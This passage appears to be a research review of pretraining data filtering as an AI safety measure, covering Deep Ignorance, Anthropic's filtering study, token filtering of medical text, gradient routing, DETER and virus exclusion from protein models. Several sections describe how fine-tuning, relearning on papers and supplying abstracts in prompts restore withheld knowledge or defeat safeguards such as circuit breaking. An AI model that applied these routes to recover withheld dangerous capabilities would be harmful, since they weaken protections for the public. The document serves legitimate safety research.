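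The argument that human data limits performance is therefore strongest when a system would otherwise only imitate people and can instead practise and find out how well it did. Deleting a subject from a pretraining corpus creates neither condition, because the model still learns only by predicting human text.

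## Withholding text about biological weapons

Developers who filter text for safety want the model to become worse at something, and biological weapons are the usual example. A model that never learned the relevant facts cannot reveal them from memory, however a user asks. *Deep Ignorance*, a study by O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is the most detailed public test of this idea. It focuses mainly on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall it or monitor how people use it, and a little fine-tuning is enough to undo its training to refuse dangerous requests.

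The team avoided truly dangerous material and measured knowledge of the forget domain with WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and laboratory techniques. The questions are harmless but cover some of what a weapons-maker would need to know. A low score means a model lacks this background knowledge. The test does not measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon, which would also take other abilities.

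### Two stages of filtering

The filter begins with a keyword list, which takes little compute to run over more than 400 million documents. The team had Llama 3.3 70B extract specialised terms from some 15,000 research papers that experts had assigned to the forget domain. They then dropped terms that are also common in general biology, which left 6,178. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of these terms. On labelled test documents, the list flagged 98 per cent of those in the forget domain, but only about half of the documents it flagged belonged there.

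The second stage is a classifier that can clear the harmless documents. The team fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small model suited to sorting text, on about 198,000 labelled examples. The classifier gives each flagged document a score between 0 and 1, and the filter removes those that score above 0.0105. Because the cut-off is low, the filter misses little but also removes a lot of harmless text. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training.

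The two main filtered models differ only in the last 50 billion of their 550 billion training tokens. For the first 500 billion, the team filtered both models' data by keywords alone, which removed 8.42 per cent of the documents. For the last stage, their "strong filter" again used only keywords and removed 9.36 per cent, while their "weak filter" added the classifier and removed 4.96 per cent. Only the weak-filter model was trained on replacement text, which came from flagged documents that the classifier had cleared. The names are a little misleading, since the weak-filter model was also trained mostly on strictly filtered text.

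Some of the removed text had nothing to do with weapons. A small random sample of what the weak filter removed includes a news report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament, and a programmer's question about hiding the workings of a piece of software. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters probably remove many harmless documents. The University of Oxford's press release, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, overstates the filters' precision when it describes the removed 8–9 per cent as "only the relevant materials".

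### What the filtered models knew

The team tested the models on the forget domain in two ways. The first was a multiple-choice test of the 868 questions left after the team removed the easily guessed ones. In the second, the team presented each answer separately and counted the one to which the model assigned the highest probability as its choice. Guessing gives 25 per cent on both. The scores below, in per cent, come from *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page where EleutherAI released the models.

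| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget domain, multiple choice | 43.0 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Forget domain, answers judged separately | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| MMLU (school, university and professional subjects) | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4 | 76.9 | 75.7 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.8 | 55.8 | 55.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 54.1 | 47.3 |

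On the multiple-choice test, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance and the weak-filter model scored 9 points above, so the weak filter halved the above-chance score. When the models had to judge each answer separately, the weak filter removed about 84 per cent of the above-chance score and the strong filter removed all of it.

The difference between the two tests may partly reflect test-taking skill, because a model that sees all four options can rule out the implausible ones. On the 405 questions the team had set aside as too easy to guess, the filtered models still scored 49 and 57 per cent. But unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests does not explain the drop. When the team trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models on almost 99,000 ordinary multiple-choice questions, both gained about 2 points and the gap between them stayed at nearly 10 points.

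A much lighter filter, with a classifier cut-off of 0.5, had a smaller effect. It removed only 0.94 per cent of the pretraining documents and 2.02 per cent of those in the last stage. The resulting model scored 38.0 per cent on the multiple-choice test and 29.4 per cent on the other test. Removing the most obviously relevant documents thus took away a good part of the knowledge, but the model evidently learned some of the rest from less obviously relevant ones.

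The unfiltered model also had limited knowledge of the subject. The team trained it only until it passed 50 per cent on the full set of questions, while other open models of about the same size scored up to 65 per cent on the harder multiple-choice subset. The filters therefore had less knowledge to remove than they would in a stronger model.

### Whether anything else improved

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering had only minor effects on general test scores, including in high-school and college biology, though they claim "no apparent net degradation" only for abilities outside biology. The average MMLU score fell by 1.7 points with the strong filter and by 0.1 with the weak one. O'Brien has since said that replacing the flagged documents with more general biology prevents most of the loss of harmless knowledge. None of this suggests that removing the dangerous material makes a model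 better at ordinary biology.

The only large rise was 7 points on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can follow a whole passage by asking it to supply the last word. Several details suggest that the missing biology did not cause it. The strong-filter model, which had lost slightly more text, gained only 0.2 points. Before the last 50 billion tokens of training, two filtered models scored 60.8 and 60.6, slightly below the unfiltered model's 63.0. LAMBADA scores also vary considerably for reasons unrelated to filtering. Elsewhere in their paper, O'Brien and colleagues report 51.9 instead of 47.1 for the unfiltered model, which would shrink the gain to about 2 points. The extra training on multiple-choice questions raised LAMBADA scores by 8 to 10 points in both filtered and unfiltered models. With only one model for each kind of filter, the replacement text or chance could account for the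 whole difference.

### How much further training restored

To test how easily the knowledge would come back, O'Brien and colleagues trained the finished models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of research papers from the forget domain, the same kind of papers the exam questions were based on. All the models improved, but they report that the filtered ones still did noticeably worse than the unfiltered model. Models with a safeguard added after pretraining returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of the same training. Even training on Wikipedia articles undid that safeguard, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This suggests that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, while the added safeguard had only suppressed it.

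The filtered models did not catch up quickly once they had the right papers. This counts against the idea that a gap in the data makes a model more adaptive, because a model that had become better at filling gaps should have caught up quickly.

Stephen Casper, who led these tests, said in the Oxford press release that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This is too strong, because the scores did rise, and the further training used only 300 million tokens, less than 0.1 per cent of what the models had already been trained on. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle for an attacker would be finding good text, since the makers of WMDP spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests. They do not expect filtering to withstand an unlimited supply of such text.

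O'Brien and colleagues also trained the filtered models on false information about the forget domain. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the domain's papers with wrong facts and added the results to the last stage of training. One version would look plausible to a layperson, and the other was close to nonsense. This slightly slowed relearning on the multiple-choice test, but more often it raised the filtered models' scores on the forget domain. The team suspects that even wrong text made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to guess better. If so, a filtered model's score can rise without the model recovering any of the missing facts.

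### When the facts are in the prompt

The filtered models could still use the withheld information when it was included in the prompt. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of papers from the forget domain. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but when the prompt included the relevant abstract, they scored almost as well as the unfiltered model.

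This required only ordinary reading, so it doesn't show that the models worked around the gap in their training. The filters had removed specialised facts but left the models able to understand a scientific abstract and find an answer in it. The unfiltered model still did slightly better, perhaps because it could combine what it read with what it already knew.

The result matters a great deal for safety, though, because a model with a search engine can find such passages itself. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing when it deals with a forbidden subject, did keep the models from using the abstracts. But every defence failed when the team both trained the models further and gave them the abstracts.

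In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues argued that a model with search would add little to the danger, since anyone could run the same searches without it. O'Brien (2026) revised this view in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of online posts. He knew how to code, but by autumn 2026 he was still getting a great deal of help from AI agents that ran his experiments, so he no longer thought access to information was a good measure of what a model adds. He also worried that the 2025 paper had made filtering look too good, and he now considers filtering insufficient by itself for open-weight models.

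### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared several classifiers on harmful and harmless documents written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, but would have cost too much to run over the whole corpus. They instead used a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, which scored 0.94. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool, so the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of documents.

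Filtering lowered accuracy on the harmful questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so the share of the above-chance score that filtering removed is

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33 per cent.

The drop is larger than the margins of error, but the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with. The drop of a third is also smaller than the drop of half or more that O'Brien and colleagues reported. The two results are hard to compare directly, though, because the studies used different questions and filters, and Anthropic describes its model only as medium-sized.

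Chen and colleagues looked most closely at ordinary chemistry and biology, where an overly strict filter did the most harm. At the cut-off they chose, they found no significant drop in these subjects or in tests of general knowledge, prose, code and mathematics, but they do not claim a gain in any of them either. At other cut-offs, filtering sometimes raised the mathematics score and sometimes lowered it, which they describe as noise in the results.

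A two-step filter that combined the small classifier with the instructed one slightly raised the score on harmful questions instead of lowering it. The team's suggested explanation is that real web pages differ from the machine-written documents the team had used to compare the classifiers. If so, the filter was removing the wrong documents. The rise is therefore poor evidence that a model compensates for missing knowledge, because this model may not have been missing much.

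### What developers say about their own models

Several developers say that they filter pretraining data for safety. O'Brien and colleagues cite documents from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, including the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They report that none of these documents gives precise details of what the developer removed, how much, or how it judged the result.

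Anthropic nevertheless "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain or make such weapons, so it released the model with stricter protections as a precaution. Whatever filtering Anthropic did was not enough to rule out this risk, but without a matched unfiltered version of the model, we can't tell how much the filtering helped. O'Brien mentions a later case in which the Chinese company Moonshot said it had filtered data to limit a new Kimi model's hacking ability, but the results it reported on its own private tests struck him as weak.

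### Narrow or broad filtering

In early 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided that filtering was not the right approach for chemical and biological weapons. Wei accepted that filtering has one major advantage, which is that a developer need not worry about someone bypassing the safeguards or stealing the parameters of a model that has no knowledge of a dangerous subject.

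But Anthropic had found that removing only text directly about these weapons had a fairly small effect on what its models could do. Broader filtering had given mixed results. More research might have improved them, but Wei thought success would probably require removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models learn to do their own research with tools. Anthropic had also tried to filter data that teaches this skill, but did not find the result reassuring enough. The company preferred classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers, because it can update them when someone finds a way past them.

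O'Brien replied that people needed to know more before drawing conclusions from this account. He asked how much harmless but related knowledge the models had lost, how carefully Anthropic had built its filters, and whether it had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. He also asked whether the tests resembled textbook questions or practical research tasks. Above all, he wanted to know what had replaced the removed text, because his own team had found this choice important and easy to overlook.

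O'Brien also suggested a way to avoid much of the harm to science. A developer could pretrain a model on filtered data and offer it to nearly all users. The developer could then train a copy further on the withheld text and give only registered users, such as biologists, access to that copy. O'Brien and colleagues had earlier proposed a cheaper arrangement, based on their test with abstracts, in which a filtered model could consult a database of sensitive biology only when working for a trusted user.

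The published results are compatible with both positions. In Anthropic's experiment, the 2.9-point drop was small, as Wei said, but it was also a third of the model's knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, the lightest filter left much of the knowledge in place, which fits Wei's account of narrow filtering. The broader filters removed much more and only slightly reduced general biology knowledge, at least on school and college questions, so broad filtering may do less harm than Wei feared. But those questions are very different from the research help that Anthropic wants its models to provide.

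Wei and O'Brien were also trying to solve different problems. Anthropic can monitor its models and screen their answers, so filtering is useful only if it adds to those protections. The developer of an open-weight model loses control of such protections on release, so even partly limiting what the model knows may be worthwhile. O'Brien's own experiment with the abstracts supports Wei's position on models with tools.

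### Whether a stronger model could infer the rest

In the online discussion of Wei's post, one participant offered another reason why filtering might become less effective. As models get better at generalising, they may be able to infer the withheld information from everything else they know. Another replied that this was plausible but there seemed to be no evidence for it, and a third objected that a good argument is a kind of evidence.

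The argument has some force. People worked out the dangerous knowledge once, so in principle a sufficiently capable model could do so again. A reader of O'Brien's posts had earlier argued that the reasoning a model would need to reconstruct dangerous knowledge is the same reasoning that makes it useful elsewhere, so a developer could not remove it without making the model less useful. But much of biology consists of experimental results that are hard to deduce from general principles, and a model without a laboratory would have to find them in the text that remained in its training data.

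Neither experiment found such inference. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained on plenty of general biology, but the strongly filtered one did no better than chance when it had to judge each answer separately. This is only weak evidence about current systems, because those models were small, had limited knowledge, and were not trained to work through problems step by step. A proper test would compare filtered and unfiltered versions of a strong reasoning model on questions whose answers appear nowhere in the remaining text. O'Brien himself now predicts that even aggressive filtering will work only for a time as models improve. In his reply to Wei, he said that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research wanted to measure how the effect of filtering changes with scale but had lacked the compute. Rathi and Radford have measured part of that trend, using medical text instead of text about weapons.

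## Withholding medical text from models of increasing size

Rathi and Radford tested how the effect of filtering changes with model size by removing medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because models of this size are too weak to show any truly dangerous ability. They wanted to preserve the models' ability in biology, a neighbouring subject. The filtered models fell further behind the unfiltered ones in medicine as model size increased.

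The forget domain covered symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, drugs, human physiology and virology, but not psychiatry, public health or pregnancy. All the models were trained on FineWeb-Edu because even the largest model did poorly on medical tests when trained on ordinary FineWeb.

### Filtering whole documents or single tokens

The filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed whole documents, but much medical information appears in documents about other subjects. Rathi and Radford found medical tokens in about 77 per cent of FineWeb-Edu documents. Their document filter flagged only 18 per cent of documents, and half of the tokens in those were not medical. A document filter therefore misses medical passages and also deletes non-medical text.

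The alternative is to filter single tokens. Suppose an adventure novel contains the sentence "The captain treated the fever with quinine and sailed for Lisbon", and a classifier marks "treated the fever with quinine" as medical. In the table, each □ stands for a marker that hides one word.

| Method | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering, novel judged non-medical | The captain treated the fever with quinine and sailed for Lisbon | Every word |
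| Document filtering, novel judged medical | Nothing | Nothing |
| Loss masking | The captain treated the fever with quinine and sailed for Lisbon | "The captain" and "and sailed for Lisbon" |
| Token removal | The captain □ □ □ □ □ and sailed for Lisbon | "The captain" and "and sailed for Lisbon" |

A document filter would probably keep the novel, and the model could learn from it that quinine treats fever. Loss masking keeps the medical words in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. The model may still learn something about their meaning, because they help it predict the words that follow. Token removal prevents this too, but it leaves gaps in the text.

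Token filtering needs a label for every token, which is harder to get than a label for every document. Rathi and Radford first used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can describe, such as "references to health". They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with some medical activity. They used these labels to train a much smaller classifier, which reads the text in both directions because a word like "virus" may be a medical or a computing term. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.89 on web documents.

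They then compared the two approaches in models with 521 million parameters, varying the filters' strictness to remove between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens. When both approaches reduced performance on medicine by the same amount, token filtering reduced performance on biology less.

### Calculating the slowdown

The effective compute slowdown comes from the loss curve of the unfiltered models. Rathi and Radford trained unfiltered models of several sizes and plotted their loss on medical articles against the compute used to train them. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lie close to a straight line, which corresponds to

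loss = a × (compute)^(−α),

where a and α are positive constants. They then found the point on this line with the same loss as a given filtered model, read off the compute, and compared it with what the filtered model had used.

Suppose the unfiltered models' medical loss falls by an eighth with every tenfold increase in compute, for example from 4.00 with 1 unit of compute to 3.50 with 10, 3.06 with 100 and 2.68 with 1,000. Two filtered models might then compare as follows.

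| Compute of the filtered model | Its medical loss | Compute an unfiltered model needs for that loss | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.00 | 1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 3.50 | 10 | 100 |

The larger filtered model predicts medical text better than the smaller one. But the unfiltered models improve faster, from 3.50 to 2.68 over the same range, so the slowdown grows from 10-fold to 100-fold. Rathi and Radford found this pattern with both document and token filtering. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal.

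The figure of 7,000 is probably not very precise. In a series of models like this one, compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, so the largest model used about 900 times as much as the smallest. An unfiltered model with a 7,000th of the largest model's compute would be well below the smallest in the series, so the figure seems to come from extending the line beyond the data. Loss also falls slowly as compute grows, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to a very large difference in compute. In the invented example, a gap of 0.82 in loss corresponds to a hundredfold slowdown.

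### What the filtered models could do

With token filtering, a model is never trained to predict medical words, so its loss on medical text may be high even when it has learned something relevant. Rathi and Radford therefore also gave their largest models some training on ordinary multiple-choice tests and then tested them with questions.

The filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores but did not noticeably change scores in other sciences or in non-scientific subjects. Nothing in these results suggests that removing medical text made the models better at related subjects.

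The models also answered common health questions in their own words, and another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the answers. Token filtering made correct answers ten to twenty times rarer. When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named food contaminated with a bacterium. The model with loss masking gave "bullying, peer pressure, and social media" as the cause, and the one with token removal described a kind of cell division. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all the filtered models started comparing temperatures, as if the question were about cold weather. In a sense, these models did make up for the missing text, but with guesses based on how a word looks or what else it can mean.

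### Whether larger models fill the gap

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They trained the filtered models on web text, code, general research papers and virology papers, but left out papers on cybersecurity and nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a less common programming language. As the filtered models grew, they kept pace with unfiltered models on general text and virology but fell further behind on the missing subjects.

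Roland and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. A small model is still learning how language works, which it can learn from almost any text. A filtered small model can therefore make most of the same gains in nuclear physics as an unfiltered one. A larger model has already learned the general patterns, so more of its progress depends on facts about the subject, which filtering removes from the training data.

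On this account, larger models infer more about a missing subject, since their loss on it keeps falling, but they infer it much more slowly than an unfiltered model learns it from the text. This is evidence that a larger model does not make up for a gap in its data, at least at these sizes.

The trend may not extend far beyond the models tested. These models, like those in *Deep Ignorance*, were small and had not learned to reason through problems step by step. Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters, and they measured only loss. Rathi and Radford's exam results don't establish a trend with size, because even the smaller models trained on unfiltered data were too weak for the exams to be informative.

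A narrower subject than medicine, with only a few key steps, might also be easier to infer, and other kinds of data, such as protein sequences, may behave differently. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility of "U-shaped" scaling, in which filtering becomes more effective as models grow to a certain size, then less effective beyond it. A very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses or that it finds with a search tool.

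### Learning to refuse medical questions

Developers usually want a model to decline dangerous questions as well as to lack the answers. Filtering could make declining harder, because a model that knows nothing about a subject might not recognise questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to give one-sentence refusals to health questions while still following ordinary instructions. They then gave the models new health questions and new ordinary instructions.

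The model with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model, and the model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Token filtering therefore helped only when it hid the medical words completely.

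Rathi and Radford think the model learns to separate words it has practised from words it has not. If so, it can refuse medical questions without any medical knowledge, by recognising that the words are unfamiliar. They found some support for this: a simple classifier reading the models' internal activity could tell medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as it could in an unfiltered model. In small models with token filtering, however, the classifier was much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse medicine as a whole, but would find it hard to make it refuse one branch and discuss another.

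Earlier studies of toxic text found the opposite, that models exposed to less of it are harder to train to respond well to it. Rathi and Radford see no contradiction, because toxic remarks consist mostly of ordinary words that also appear elsewhere in the training data, so they are not unfamiliar enough to make that training easier.

In these experiments, a filtered model clearly outperformed an unfiltered one only at refusal. This is useful to a developer, but the model learned it through explicit refusal training, and it did not make the model better at medicine or anything else.

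### Confining a subject to removable parameters

In their experiments on medical text, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels and found that even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Filtering was also about ten times less effective when it began only after 40 per cent of training. A stricter cut-off can compensate for a poor classifier if the model is large enough, but it also removes more useful text.

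Gradient routing trains the model on the unwanted text but controls which parameters that text can change, so that the developer can delete those parameters later. A gradient is the set of small adjustments to the parameters that would lower the loss on a piece of text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version called selective gradient masking. They reserved a small number of parameters in each layer for the forget domain and divided the training text into three groups.

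- For text that the classifier assigns to the forget domain, the whole model makes the predictions, but training changes only the reserved parameters.
- For text that is clearly about something else, the reserved parameters are zero, so the rest of the model learns to manage without them.
- For everything else, the whole model makes the predictions and training can change all of it.

At the end the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero for good.

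The method tolerates labelling errors because the reserved parameters also learn from forget-domain text that the classifier missed. Early in training, the labelled examples make these parameters good at predicting the forget domain. The model then relies on them to predict unlabelled passages on the same subject, so they receive much of the adjustment from those passages. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring the gradients from unlabelled text. Passages from the forget domain changed the reserved parameters far more, relative to their size, than the rest of the model. However, the other parameters still received adjustments almost as large from the forget domain as from other text, so the size of the adjustments does not fully explain why the other parameters end up with so little knowledge of the forget domain.

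They measured the leakage with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the forget domain. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. The leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

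In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on the English Wikipedia, with biology as the domain to forget. They compared their method with a filter that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. For each model, they estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The table shows the difference between that estimate and the compute actually used to train the unfiltered model.

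| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Culture, geography and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering biology | −95% | −7% | +10% |
| Filtering biology and related subjects | −96% | −67% | +15% |
| Selective gradient masking | −99% | −38% | −5% |

In the first row, removing biology made the model slightly worse at neighbouring subjects and better at distant ones. Shilov and colleagues attribute the improvement to the text that replaced biology, since the filtered models were trained for the same number of steps, with more text about culture, geography and history. The gain looks large given that biology made up only 3.7 per cent of the tokens, but converting loss to compute greatly magnifies small errors, and the conversion relies on a curve fitted to only four models.

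Selective gradient masking removed the most biology knowledge. Its 99 per cent reduction is about a 100-fold slowdown, compared with about 20-fold for the biology filter. It also harmed medicine, chemistry and environment much more than the filter, and slightly reduced general knowledge. Shilov and colleagues still consider it the better compromise, because for any given loss on the neighbouring subjects, their model had a higher loss on biology. A developer who cares more about preserving chemistry than about removing the last of the biology might prefer the simple filter.

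Roland and colleagues' method extends this idea to several subjects by giving each sensitive subject its own small module, which the developer can switch on or off after training. One model can then replace several filtered ones, so a developer could offer trusted users the kind of separate version that O'Brien suggested. The method closely matched filtering at every size up to 5 billion parameters.

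When half the labels were missing, the modular method was better than filtering at withholding all the sensitive subjects from models with 400 million parameters. On those subjects, the filtered model matched an unfiltered model trained with 85 per cent of the full compute, while the modular model matched one trained with only 60 per cent. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, describes the results as preliminary and has not used the method in its production models.

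### Training against the subject

Filtering removes text on a subject but doesn't train the model against it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) do both during pretraining in *DETER*. They removed the most medical fifth of FineWeb-Edu and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that changed the parameters to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. This added only about 2 per cent to the compute.

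They then fine-tuned the models on medical research papers and counted how many tokens each needed before its loss on other medical papers matched that of an unfiltered model of the same size. For comparison, they did the same with document filtering, token removal and RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal representation of a subject. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

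| Parameters | Document filtering | RMU | Token removal | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER required just over 20 times as many tokens as document filtering alone, so training against a subject did not make the model recover it faster. The DETER model was somewhat worse than the filtered one at biology and general exam questions, though the difference was far smaller than in medicine.

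As the document-filtered models grew, they needed slightly less text to match unfiltered models of the same size, even though those unfiltered models were also stronger. Rathi and Radford similarly found that larger models needed fewer fine-tuning tokens in proportion to their original training. In this sense, larger models are more adaptive. But larger models generally learn more from each example, and neither study suggests that filtering causes them to adapt faster.

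The largest amount in the table, 2.09 million tokens, is about 0.01 per cent of the model's pretraining, or roughly the text of a few hundred research papers. Such quick recovery seems hard to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models still lagged behind after 300 million tokens of relevant papers.

The different measures probably explain much of the contrast. When the filtered model with 521 million parameters had caught up on research papers, Glarou and Jaggi checked its loss on the correct answers to medical questions. The gap with the unfiltered model had not narrowed: it was 1.37 before fine-tuning and 1.54 after. The model had presumably learned the style and common vocabulary of research papers, which lowered its loss on them without teaching it the missing medicine. The same caution applies to DETER's twentyfold advantage. On the medical questions, the DETER models stayed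 behind the document-filtered ones throughout the longest fine-tuning runs, but by the end they did no worse than the models with token removal.

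## Withholding viruses from protein and genome models

In the experiments on medical text, larger models fell further behind on a withheld subject, but mostly as measured by loss. Protein language models, which learn from biological sequences instead of text, allow a broader test because researchers can compare their predictions with laboratory measurements. Developers have also deliberately left viruses out of the training data for several of the protein models they have released.

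### What a protein language model predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, smaller molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. Biologists write it as a string of letters, one per amino acid. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian*, which introduces a recent family of protein models, compares their training to filling in the blanks in "To __ or not to __". Developers hide some of the letters, and training adjusts the model to give the hidden ones a higher probability. The model can use the letters on both sides of each gap.

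This teaches the model some biology because mutations that ruin a protein tend to die out. The sequences that survive therefore reflect what a protein needs in order to fold and do its job. A model that predicts them well can also estimate how much damage a mutation would do. Researchers hide the position that changes and calculate

score = log P(new amino acid) − log P(original amino acid).

Suppose the model gives the original amino acid a probability of 0.6 and two replacements 0.3 and 0.03. The replacements score −0.7 and −3.0, so the model ranks the second as more harmful. Researchers then compare the model's ranking with experiments that measured the effects of many mutations in the same protein. They usually measure agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

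The same ability could help someone alter a dangerous virus, and developers usually release these models with open weights. Some developers therefore leave viruses out of the training data, while others see little need to. *Protein Set Transformer*, for example, which presents a model built for studying viruses, describes the risk of a human pandemic as low, partly because only 0.2 per cent of the viruses in the model's training data infect people.

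### ESM3-open and Evo 2

Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, describe ESM3-open, a protein model with 1.4 billion parameters that they released to academic researchers. They removed 10.6 million sequences from its training data: those unique to viruses and those from a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. ESM3 models also accept keywords describing the protein a user wants, and they deleted the 14 per cent of keywords that related to viruses or toxins.

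For comparison, they trained an unfiltered model with the same amount of compute. Filtering lowered the rank correlation for mutations in viral proteins from 0.28 to 0.17, but only from 0.46 to 0.45 for other proteins. On viral proteins, ESM3-open did about as well as a simple table of how often one amino acid replaces another in nature. Its predictions of viral protein structures were slightly worse than the unfiltered model's, scoring 0.63 instead of 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Its predictions of other structures were also very slightly worse, so there is no sign that filtering helped in neighbouring subjects. The comparison used only one pair of models of the same size, so it can't show whether the effect of filtering grows with scale.

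*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes a model trained on DNA. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. The developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants) but kept viruses that infect bacteria. The model was poor at predicting the excluded genomes, and its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory results. When the developers tried to generate such proteins with it, the output was effectively random.

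Successful filtering would produce these results, but Evo 2 has no unfiltered version to compare them with. An unfiltered model might also have done badly, because viruses are hard for these models even when the training data include them. The unfiltered version of ESM3-open, for example, was much worse on viral proteins than on others. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) reports that ESM models place viral proteins between ordinary cellular proteins, which the models predict well, and random sequences.

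### Four filters and five sizes of model

The most thorough test is *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other groups. They trained models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models. The full training set contained 49.5 million sequences. Each broader filter removed all the sequences the narrower ones did, and more.

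| What the filter removed | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and similar non-viral proteins | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The team trained every model on about 315 billion tokens, many more than the training set contains. No new data replaced the viral proteins, so the filtered models trained on the remaining proteins slightly more often. At 3 billion parameters, the team trained only the unfiltered model and the two with the broadest filters.

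The researchers tested each model in three ways. They measured its loss on 5,161 viral and 3,000 non-viral sequences held back from training. They compared its mutation scores with 217 sets of laboratory measurements, 31 of them from viral proteins. They also tested whether the model's internal activity shows which amino acids touch when a protein folds.

For this last test, called contact prediction, the team fitted a simple statistical formula that uses the model's attention weights to predict which pairs of amino acids are in contact. These weights control how much each position in the sequence influences the others. For a protein of 300 amino acids, for example, the team counted the share of the formula's 300 most confident predictions that were right. They included only pairs at least 24 places apart in the chain, where contact is hardest to predict, and tested 1,403 viral proteins and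 1,403 non-viral ones of similar length.

### How the effect grew with size

The table compares models trained without any viruses to models of the same size trained on unfiltered data. All the figures are for viral proteins. Lower loss is better, as are higher correlation and precision.

| Parameters | Change in loss | Change in rank correlation | Change in contact precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.001 | No material drop |
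| 35 million | +0.019 | −0.002 | No material drop |
| 150 million | +0.074 | −0.019 | −1.58 points |
| 650 million | +0.125 | −0.068 | −1.70 points |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | −0.124 | −2.80 points |

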